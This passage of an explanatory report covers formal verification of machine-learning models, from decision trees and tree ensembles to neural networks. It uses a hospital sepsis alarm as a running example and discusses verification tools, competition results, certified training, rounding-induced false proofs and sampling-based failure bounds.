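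Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues, however, that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many interesting real-world problems. It also warns that flexible models easily overfit, or learn chance patterns in the training data, especially when each case has many measurements. A network may therefore be more accurate than a simpler model on the training cases but not on held-out ones.

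### Readable models that may be hard to verify

If the hospital gives up accuracy to get a proof, it should measure the accuracy gap for a model that a verifier can handle. Small decision trees usually qualify. Additive models may be readable without being easy to verify, and so may kernel methods such as KernelICL, which predict from similar past cases.

In an additive model with one curve per measurement, the score never falls as lactate rises if the lactate curve never falls, so the lactate property is easy to prove. Terms for pairs of measurements make the proof only slightly harder. The computer then compares each lactate level with the next, assuming the worst value of each partner measurement in turn.

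It is harder to check the doctors' requirement that every patient with high lactate and low blood pressure must set off the alarm. The computer has to find the lowest total score such a patient could get. With single curves, it can add up the lowest point of each. With pairs, the age that gives the lowest value in one term may give a high value in another, so the computer has to consider the measurements together. A program could probably do this for a few pairs, but no known method is fast for every model of this kind.

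It is easy to prove that KernelICL's predictions lie between zero and one, because each is a weighted average of zeros and ones. Proving the lactate property would mean analysing the transformer that determines which past patients count as similar, because a rise in lactate can change all the weights at once. The model that Elhadri and colleagues propose has a similar structure, with a readable last step on top of an ordinary neural network. They describe the network's internal features with short rules, but a proof about those rules would not be a proof about the model, because in the examples they list for the income data, each rule covers only between 24 and 82 per cent of the cases that strongly activate its feature.

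## Proving properties of decision trees and tree ensembles

A single decision tree is one of the easiest models to verify. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, defined by a range for every measurement, and the tree gives the same score to every patient in the box. The boxes do not overlap and together contain every possible patient, so a verifier can cover all patients by checking every leaf.

### A sepsis tree with five leaves

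Suppose the hospital's analysts began with this small tree and set the alarm threshold at 0.20.

| Leaf | Lactate | Systolic blood pressure | Pulse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 or less | Any | 110 or less | 0.02 |
| B | 2 or less | Any | Above 110 | 0.15 |
| C | Above 2 | Below 90 | Any | 0.40 |
| D | Above 2, up to 4 | 90 or more | Any | 0.10 |
| E | Above 4 | 90 or more | Any | 0.25 |

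The doctors want an alarm for every patient with a lactate above 4 and a blood pressure below 90. This requirement applies to each patient separately, so the verifier can check the leaves one at a time. Only leaf C contains such patients, and its score is above the threshold, which proves that the tree meets the requirement.

To check monotonicity, the verifier compares each pair of leaves between which a rise in lactate alone could move a patient. This excludes three of the ten pairs. A and B cover different pulse ranges, and C covers a different blood pressure range from D and E. In each of the other seven pairs, the leaf with the higher lactate must have a score at least as high. B and D fail this check, because a patient with a pulse of 120 and a blood pressure of 100 scores 0.15 at a lactate of 1.9 but only 0.10 at 2.5.

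The analysts can repair the tree by raising D's score to 0.15. All seven pairs then pass, which proves the property. The repair doesn't change who sets off the alarm, since D's score is still below the threshold of 0.20. If the threshold were 0.12, the repair would set off the alarm for everyone in D, and the analysts would do better to split D by pulse and raise the score only for people with a pulse above 110.

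A tree with 500 leaves has 124,750 pairs of leaves, which is little work for a computer. Checking local robustness takes even less. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds every leaf a record could reach if its values changed by the permitted amount. The answer is stable if all those leaves give the same answer, and the running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

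### Why adding trees together makes proof hard

In a tree ensemble, each patient lands in one leaf of every tree, and the model's score depends on the combination of leaves. Fifty trees of depth 10 have up to 1,024 leaves each, so there are up to 1,024^50 combinations, a number with 151 digits. Many of these are impossible (for example, no patient has a lactate both below 2 and above 4), but working out which are possible is part of the verification problem.

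Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to find values that meet every condition in a list, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each condition becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and minus the total number of conditions if it fails. With 13 conditions, the outputs add up to 13 if all the conditions hold, and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails. A fast method for finding positive scores would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Finding the nearest input that changes an ensemble's answer is at least as hard.

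This is a worst-case result, and ordinary ensembles may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues also translated the search for the nearest such input into a standard optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each threshold, and report acceptable running times on common models. In recognising handwritten digits, tree ensembles were consistently easier to fool than the other models in the comparison, which included a neural network. They then used a faster, approximate search to add more than 11 million confusing examples to the training of a boosted model, which became the hardest model in the comparison to fool and lost no accuracy.

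### Abstraction and refinement

VoTE, a verifier for tree ensembles, avoids examining most combinations of tree paths separately. It starts with a rough calculation and repeatedly adds detail only where necessary (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*).

Suppose the outputs of an ensemble's two trees must add up to more than 0.20 for every patient with high lactate and low blood pressure. For these patients, tree 1 gives 0.30 up to age 60 and 0.10 above it, while tree 2 gives 0 up to age 60 and 0.20 above it. VoTE first adds the two trees' lowest outputs, then their highest, which shows that the total lies between 0.10 and 0.50. This range includes totals on both sides of 0.20, so the result is "unsure". VoTE then splits the patients according to the leaves of tree 1. The total is 0.30 + 0 up to age 60 and 0.10 + 0.20 above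 it. Both equal 0.30, which is more than 0.20, so the property is proved. If tree 2 changed its output at 70 instead of 60, another split would find a counterexample, such as a 65-year-old with a total of 0.10.

The first step is the abstraction, and each split is a refinement. Once VoTE has split a box by every tree, the score in each remaining piece is exact, so it always reaches an answer given enough time. In the worst case, it has to go through an enormous number of combinations.

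Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on images of digits, allowing the brightness of every pixel to change by about 0.5 per cent of the scale. The test set contained about 10,500 images.

| Ensemble, trees of depth 10 | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 boosted trees | 94.7% | 16.1% | 293 seconds |
| Random forest of 25 trees | 94.2% | 25.7% | 12 seconds |
| 50 boosted trees | 95.7% | 16.0% | 23,292 seconds |
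| Random forest of 50 trees | 94.7% | 31.4% | 7,636 seconds |

Doubling the number of trees multiplied the verification time by about 80 for the boosted model and by more than 600 for the forest. With 75 trees, neither run finished. The time also varied greatly between images, and in one of the longer experiments a single image took 34 per cent of the total. The verifier reached a result on every image in these four runs, so the low robustness figures are due to the models. One model classified 95.7 per cent of the images correctly but kept its correct answer under all the permitted changes on only 16 per cent.

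Size alone is a poor guide to how long verification takes. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) verified other researchers' models for the same digit task. A boosted ensemble with 50 trees of depth 10 took 2 seconds, while one with 150 trees took almost two hours, and the verifier timed out on 68 images after a minute each. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. It found boosted trees easier to verify than random forests, but could not separate this from differences in depth and number of trees. A hospital with a tree ensemble would get a better estimate of verification time by running a verifier on it for an afternoon than by counting its leaves.

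### Ensembles built to be verified

Developers can also train an ensemble so that verification is sure to be fast. Suppose a laboratory's lactate readings can be wrong by up to 0.2, and one tree compares lactate with 2.0 while another compares it with 2.3. If a patient's reading is 2.15, the true value could be below 2.0 or above 2.3, so an error could change either tree's answer but not both. Adding up each tree's worst case would be too pessimistic, so a verifier has to keep track of such conflicts across all the trees.

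The conflict disappears if the two thresholds are more than 0.4 apart, because an error of 0.2 can then cross only one of them. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call an ensemble "large-spread" if any two thresholds on the same measurement in different trees differ by more than twice the permitted change. A verifier can then examine each tree separately and combine the results. For ensembles that decide by majority vote, it finds the smallest change that would fool each tree and checks whether the permitted change is enough to fool a majority.

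The training program starts with an ordinary random forest, selects trees whose thresholds conflict as little as possible, and shifts any thresholds that are still too close together. On digit images, a large-spread ensemble of 101 trees was 99 per cent accurate, the same as the ordinary forest. Verifying the ensemble took 129 seconds. Silva, a leading verifier, took 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 168 images unsettled, nearly all of which stayed unsettled even with ten minutes each. In most comparisons, accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. The largest loss was in malware detection, where accuracy fell from 98 to 88 per cent, which means errors rose from 20 to 120 per 1,000 files.

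Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues extended the idea to boosted trees in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024). In boosting, each tree can make up for restrictions on the earlier ones. When every input could vary by a small fixed amount, accuracy did not change, to the nearest percentage point. Under other limits on how the inputs could vary, accuracy fell by at most 3 points, on spam detection. In one test on clothing images, verification time fell from 3,448 seconds to 4, though on images of digits the older verifier was sometimes just as fast.

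These tests used two-class tasks, and none used tabular data like a patient's record. The developer must also choose the permitted change before training. The fast method proves only local robustness, so the hospital's lactate property needs a different approach.

### Engineering rules for a boosted ensemble

Kumar (2026) checked a similar property in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake makes the ground slide towards a river bank or similar drop. Kumar trained a boosted ensemble of 100 trees on four measurements from each of 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and checked it against four rules. The first was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. The second was that the model must not predict spreading where groundwater is more than 5 metres deep.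 The third ruled out such predictions for weak shaking far from any drop, and the fourth applied the same limit to flat ground only.

Kumar encoded the ensemble as a logical formula and gave it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy given logical and arithmetic conditions. The formula used the same 32-bit arithmetic as the trained model, and he ran every counterexample through the model itself. The ensemble broke all four rules, and the solver found each violation within a second. Testing would probably have missed some of them. Only four of the training sites were far from a drop and had weak shaking, so a random test set would contain about one such site.

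He then retrained the ensemble with a standard option that forces its output to move in only one direction as a measurement rises, and applied it to three of the four measurements. To prove the shaking rule, he had the solver check each tree separately, because a sum cannot fall if none of its parts falls. Checking all 100 trees took 0.6 seconds, whereas comparing two copies of the whole ensemble took 480. This shortcut is sound but incomplete. A failed check on one tree does not prove that the total can fall, because other trees may make up for it.

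Retraining the ensemble so that it could be proved to satisfy one rule reduced its accuracy from 82.5 to 69.3 per cent. A model that always predicted "no spreading" would be right at about 58 per cent of the sites, so the retrained ensemble lost more than half of its advantage over that baseline. It still broke the other three rules. An explainable boosting machine with all four measurements constrained satisfied three rules at 67.2 per cent accuracy. It narrowly failed the groundwater rule, predicting a 50.3 per cent chance of spreading at a depth of 5.003 metres.

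The constraint may reduce accuracy by less than these figures suggest. All the sites come from one earthquake, and the unconstrained model may have learned local patterns that would not recur in another, where the constrained model could be more accurate. For the hospital, the constraint might reduce accuracy very little if higher lactate goes with higher risk throughout its records. The hospital could therefore add a constrained boosted ensemble to its shortlist, prove the lactate property in about a second, and measure the loss of accuracy on its own patients.

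Kumar's results also confirm that a readable model can be slow to verify. Checking the rule about weak shaking took 1,331 seconds for an unconstrained explainable boosting machine, which uses pairs of measurements, but under a second for the boosted trees.

### Fairness of tree ensembles

Fairness researchers have recently looked for two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as sex or age, but whose scores differ by more than a set margin. Deciding whether an ensemble allows such a pair is NP-hard, though existing tools can do it for fairly large models. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, argue that finding one pair gives too little information. A lender can't tell from it whether the unfairness affects one odd combination of values or most possible applicants.

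They therefore count the affected regions. An ensemble that compares income with three thresholds and age with two divides applicants into 4 × 3 = 12 regions, each with a single score. A region is affected if changing age alone could move the score by more than the margin. Their program, XCount, estimates the count to within a stated error with a stated confidence. They tested it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. The uncertainty comes from the algorithm's random choices, not from a sample of applicants, so the estimate needs no assumption about who applies in future. But a region with thousands of applicants counts the same as an empty one, so the result isn't the share of customers at risk.

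*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives another reason to measure how unfair a model is. If a fairness property also lets continuous values such as income differ slightly between the two people, any model whose decisions depend on income will fail it, just as it would fail strict global robustness.

### Copying a neural network into a tree

Bastani and colleagues produced their Pong tree with a method they call VIPER. It is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. A tree trained only on recordings of a network's play will sooner or later make a different move and reach a position that is not in the recordings. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the positions the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on the old and new records together. It repeats this for several rounds and gives more weight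 to positions where a wrong move would do more harm.

Besides the toy game, the researchers distilled a tree for a version of Atari Pong and analysed its local robustness. They also proved that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the original networks. These were small control problems, and the proofs for the toy game and the pole depend on equations for how the ball or cart moves.

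The proofs cover the trees, not the networks. If the hospital distilled its network into a tree that agreed with it on 97 per cent of patients, the two would disagree on 3,000 of the 100,000 patients a year, and the verifier would have checked only the tree's answers.

A tree ensemble can break a requirement even when all its training examples satisfy it, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani showed in 2021. They started with 45 neural networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system that was supposed to meet ten requirements. The networks were already known to break some of these. They sampled two million inputs for each network and replaced every example that broke a requirement. The boosted ensembles they trained on this data agreed with the networks on more than 95 per cent of held-out examples, but VoTE still found violations in 7 of 175 checks.

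### What the proofs leave open

A verifier does not check the labels a model learned from, so the lactate property can hold even if the records leave out sepsis cases that doctors missed. The proofs also assume the measurements are correct. If a machine reads lactate 1 point too low, a patient with a true value of 4.5 and a blood pressure of 100 lands in leaf D instead of leaf E, and no alarm sounds. A proof of local robustness for errors up to 0.2 would not cover an error this large. Missing values need a separate check, because many programs for boosted trees send them down a default branch, which a proof about numerical comparisons may leave out.

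A proof can still hold after a distribution shift makes the model worse. Suppose the hospital starts to admit many patients who take a drug that raises the pulse. More patients then land in leaf B, but a much smaller share of them may have sepsis, which would make the leaf's score of 0.15 too high. The lactate property still holds because it covers every possible patient. Kumar's proofs, by contrast, cover only shaking between 0.33 and 0.57 times the acceleration of gravity. An engineer could widen the range to include stronger earthquakes and run the solver again. That might prove that predicted risk keeps rising or stays level, but the engineer would need records from such earthquakes to check whether the predictions are right.

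## Proving properties of neural networks

The 300 ReLU units in the hospital's network have 2^300 possible combinations of zero and positive outputs, so a verifier can't check them one by one, as it can the leaves of a tree. It calculates limits on the output for a whole set of inputs at once and splits the set if the limits are too loose, as VoTE does with tree ensembles.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method follows ranges through the network one layer at a time. Suppose each input to a layer lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A unit's sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit:

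lowest sum = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

highest sum = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and b is a constant. ReLU turns any negative limit into zero, and the resulting ranges are the inputs to the next layer. The true output always lies inside the final range, so the method is sound, but the range may be much too wide.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how the interval method can overestimate a network's output range. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The second layer adds y₁ and y₂, and the interval method gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total. The true range is −2 to 2, because x₂ cancels out and leaves 2x₁. To reach 4, x₂ would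 have to be 1 in y₁ and −1 in y₂.

The excess can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the middle layers of networks that recognise digits and compared the results with those of a tighter method. The output limits were off by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### Linear bounds

A method called CROWN avoids much of this loss by recording how each quantity depends on the original inputs. In the example, it keeps the formula 2x₁ and gets the exact range. ReLU makes this harder because its graph bends at zero, so no single straight line matches it on both sides. CROWN encloses the bend between two lines. If a unit's sum y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

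αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Suppose the network in the example applies ReLU to each sum before adding them, so its output is z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true range of z is 0 to 2, and intervals give 0 to 4. With l = −2 and u = 2, CROWN's upper line is y/2 + 1 for each unit. Adding the two lines gives an upper bound on z of x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

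The lower limit depends on the choice of slope. A slope of 1 for both units gives 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while a slope of 0 gives the exact lower limit of 0. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes in small steps to find good ones, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor search can only make the limits looser.

ReLU's bend matters only for some units. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe a program that first runs the interval method to find the "unstable" units, whose sums might be either negative or positive. For each of the other units, ReLU either always leaves the sum unchanged or always turns it into zero, so the program can treat the unit exactly. If 280 of the hospital network's 300 units are stable for some group of patients, at most 2^20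 combinations remain, or about a million.

### Branch and bound

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that z never exceeds 2.5. CROWN's upper limit for z is 3, so it returns "unknown". A complete verifier then splits the problem into two cases, one where x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero and one where it is positive.

In the first case, the first ReLU outputs zero, and the upper line for the second gives a limit of 2, which proves the property there. In the second case, the limit is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If that is positive too, z equals 2x₁, and if not, z equals x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the property holds everywhere. The verifier needed three cases instead of four because the first required no further split. If the engineer had asked whether z stays below 1.5, the same search would have found a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where z is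 2.

This procedure is called branch and bound. In the worst case it has to split on every unstable unit, and each split can double the number of cases. No known method avoids this for all networks. In the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the proof uses 3-SAT, the same logic puzzle that Kantchelian and colleagues used for tree ensembles. The annual verification competition includes a benchmark of 100 such puzzles encoded as ReLU networks. In each network, one output reaches 1 only if the inputs meet every condition in the puzzle, and a second output rises above zero if any input is not exactly 0 or 1.

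Verifiers have become faster mainly by using less computation on each case and skipping more cases. α,β-CROWN, a leading tool, includes the assumptions from earlier splits in its formulas for the limits, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of cases at once. NeuralSAT, another leading tool, records combinations of unit states it has found to be impossible and skips later cases that contain them.

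### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The competition, known as VNN-COMP, gives the best public comparison of these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Research groups and companies propose benchmarks, each a set of networks with properties to prove or refute. The teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test cases, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The proposers set a time limit for each case, and the limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so a benchmark with 12 cases counts as much as one with 1,000.

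Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The main track had 16 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 1,600.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 1,566.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 1,430.2 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 1,228.4 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 987.2 |
| NNV | 747 | 354 | 796.4 |
| nnenum | 810 | 786 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 317 | 593.3 |

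These numbers rank the tools, but they don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on a typical network. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks, and for some image tasks the cases are harder than average because the team removed those that a basic version of CROWN could prove. For the vision transformers, it also removed cases where a standard search found a counterexample.

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN came first, as it has every year since 2021. A new tool, vibecheck, came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A deliberately simple tool came ninth. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question. Its developer entered it partly to find out how much a non-expert could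 prove with modest equipment.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The competition's networks vary enormously in size, and the larger ones are not always harder to verify.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice given in stated regions of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The same answer when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
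| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | An output limit over a whole square of inputs |
| VGG16, photograph classification | 138 million | 150,528 | The same answer when chosen pixels change, from one pixel to all of them |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per check. Because these networks have only five inputs, a verifier can also split the range of each input. Dividing each range into ten parts gives 100,000 small boxes, which a graphics processor can handle easily. Doing the same with the 3,072 inputs of the vision transformers would give 10^3072 boxes.

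These simplified transformers have only a few times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and they classify only about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but in the easiest checks only one pixel of one photograph varies, so most of the calculation is fixed. The 2026 benchmark contained 18 of these checks and allowed an average of 20 minutes for each.

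A benchmark called Relusplitter gives the clearest evidence that size is not the main problem. Its program rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but some stable units become unstable. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but verifying it takes longer.

Widening the permitted input ranges has a similar effect, since it makes more units unstable. This matters for the hospital because its lactate property covers every possible patient. The competition's benchmark on the life of aircraft parts also tests monotonicity, but only for shifts of 5 to 20 per cent from a given set of readings. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers every state of a control system within set limits, but has only two to six inputs. A sepsis network might have 30 inputs, each with a wide range. If a verifier couldn't prove the lactate property for the whole range, the hospital could try to prove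 it for narrower groups of patients and find out where the proof fails.

### Training a network to be provable

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's errors on the training images. Certified training calculates limits on the outputs for every image within a permitted distance of each training image, often with the interval method. It then reduces the worst error that those limits allow. Adversarial training takes less computation. The program searches for a nearby image that the network gets wrong and trains on it. This tends to make a network more robust, but the search can miss images that the network gets wrong, and the training doesn't aim to make the limits tight.

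Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers with certified training that the benchmark's proposer describes as state of the art. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, with smaller pictures and 200 classes.

| Images | Permitted change to each pixel value | Right | Right and proved robust | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
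| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary classifiers have long made fewer than 50 errors per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The certified network for the smaller change makes 165, and the one for the larger change makes 428. Part of the difference between ordinary and certified networks may come from their design, since the best ordinary classifiers are usually larger. But the two certified networks have the same design, which suggests that most of the increase from 165 to 428 comes from guaranteeing robustness to larger changes.

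The loss of accuracy probably arises because a network with tight limits can't respond sharply to small differences in its input. This protects it from small changes but also makes similar classes harder to tell apart. An ordinary classifier can make these distinctions, but an attacker can usually fool it with such small changes. The better choice depends on whether anyone is likely to tamper with the images.

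A faster verifier would close only part of the gap between a network's accuracy and its provable robustness. In the first row, that gap is 17.5 percentage points. Unsettled cases account for at most 6.6 of those points. On at least 10.9 per cent of images, the network is right but the verifier found a nearby image that changes its answer.

Surprisingly, fewer cases in the table stayed unsettled for the larger pixel change than for the smaller one, probably because the developers trained the network meant for larger changes to have limits that stay tight over a wider range. How a network was trained can therefore matter more than the size of the change it has to withstand. Even so, verification takes a lot of computing time. Across six networks and 60,000 cases, the verifier timed out on 2,994 after 1,000 seconds each, a total of nearly 35 days of computing without an answer.

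Fewer results exist for full-size ImageNet photographs. Researchers have mostly relied on randomized smoothing for these, a sampling method that gives a statistical guarantee.

### Memory limits and attention layers

Memory is another obstacle to verifying larger networks. A verifier has to store the network's weights and a table of how each unit depends on the earlier ones. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights took up about 4 gigabytes. Verifying it in large batches took almost 27 gigabytes.

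They tried two ways of sharing the work between two graphics processors. In the first, each processor stored half the weights and half the tables, which almost exactly halved the peak memory on each. But their program then had to use the interval method for some of the middle layers, which produced the error of 792 in the six-layer network. In the second, each processor stored half the weights and assembled a full layer only when it needed one. This gave the same limits as a single processor, down to the last bit, and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

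They used this method to complete a proof for a large image classifier from the 2024 competition. They also found that the adjustable slopes for each unit, rather than the weights, use most of the memory during branch and bound. Sharing the weights between more processors would therefore have limited benefit, and they suggest working on the slopes next.

Attention layers present a different difficulty. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each piece of the input, called a token, draws on the others. It calculates a list of numbers for each token, called a query, and multiplies it with a similar list for each token, called a key, to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which are used to average information from the tokens. ReLU depends on one varying number, but a score depends on products of two, and these vary together if they come from the same token.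 For example, if both numbers equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product can't be negative, but a method that treats them as independent gets a range of −1 to 1.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that this multiplication, not softmax, makes attention hard to verify. A computer can find the exact worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can vary too. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even a good approximation is hard to find.

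He also developed a method for calculating limits whose error shrinks with the square of the permitted change. Halving the change cuts the error to about a quarter, so the limits are nearly exact for small changes. He tested the method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Its limits were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. This is an advance on a real trained model, but each result covers a single head, and the changes are to the numbers the head reads, not to words in a text. A proof about the whole model would have to combine the limits from every head and all the other layers, and the errors could grow as the limits are combined.

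### When a proof is wrong

A verifier's proofs are harder to check than its counterexamples. The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so in 2025 a false proof would have counted as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

The organisers had to decide which counterexamples were valid, because rounding differences made some break the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore report the results under two rules. The strict rule required the counterexample to break the property on the organisers' own machine. The tolerant rule also accepted counterexamples that missed by at most a millionth.

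| Tool | Incorrect results, strict rule | Incorrect results, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The total rose from 62 to 495 errors, and all 433 additional errors were claimed proofs that conflicted with a newly accepted counterexample. Many of these proofs may have been right. If a property requires an output to stay below 1 and the output's true maximum is 0.9999995, the property holds, but the tolerant rule would accept the input that produces that maximum as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changes the problem, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a tool still gets full points for a counterexample whose output falls short of violating the property by up to a ten-thousandth,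 but that counterexample can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

SobolBox accounts for most of the errors because it doesn't prove anything. It runs the network on many sample inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound. Under the strict rule, the other six tools had 11,673 accepted answers and 7 incorrect ones. The low error count is reassuring, but it excludes any false proofs that nobody caught.

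Agreement between two tools is good evidence only if they don't share bugs. LeCates and Wu point out that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in 2025, both use the same program library, auto_LiRPA, to calculate their limits. A mistake in that library could cause both to produce the same false proof. A hospital that wanted to check a result with a second tool would do better to choose one with separately written code. A stronger remedy would be for verifiers to write out each proof in a form that a smaller, simpler program could check. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

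Rounding can also make a proof wrong, even when the verifier has no bugs. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that their tool, like other leading verifiers, calculates with rounded numbers, so it is sound only if rounding errors are ignored. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that changed a network's answer even though a complete verifier had declared the network robust to such changes. PyRAT's developers say their tool does account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

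The hospital could guard against ordinary rounding errors by leaving a margin. If the alarm threshold is 0.20, the analysts could use the verifier to prove that the score for very ill patients is always above 0.201. They would need to loosen the lactate property instead. Where the score should stay level as lactate rises, rounding could make it drop by a ten-millionth, which would break the property without affecting any patient. The analysts could prove that the score never falls by more than 0.001. Neither margin would protect the hospital from a malicious supplier who built the kind of network that Szász and colleagues did.

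## Bounding a failure rate by sampling

If a verifier can't prove the lactate property for the hospital's network, the analysts can still put an upper bound on how often the network breaks it, using a large random sample and a short calculation. The calculation is the same for a network of any size.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of possible test inputs on which the network fails. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean run unlikely. The largest p that still gives a clean run a 5 per cent chance satisfies

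(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n random trials without a failure, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Suppose the analysts draw 10,000 admissions at random, raise the lactate value in each by a random amount, and never see the score fall. They can then claim that the network breaks the property on fewer than 0.03 per cent of such inputs. The bound would still be useful after a failure or two, since one failure raises it to 0.047 per cent and two raise it to 0.063 per cent.

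Unlike the proof about the tree, the 0.03 per cent bound allows the score to fall for nearly 30 patients a year, and it does not identify them. It also applies only to the kind of input the analysts sampled. Sampling smaller rises in lactate, or patients from the children's ward, would have bounded a different rate.

### When failures must be extremely rare

Sampling becomes impractical when even one failure in many millions of hours is too many. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails about once every 10^10 hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still leave an average wait of 114 years.

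They examined two ways to shorten the wait. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In an experiment they analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

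The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers can't confirm such a low rate of joint failure without the same impossible amount of testing. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Models trained on the same records may have the same problem. In the hospital's held-out test, the tree and the network missed the same 18 patients, when independent errors would have overlapped on about five.

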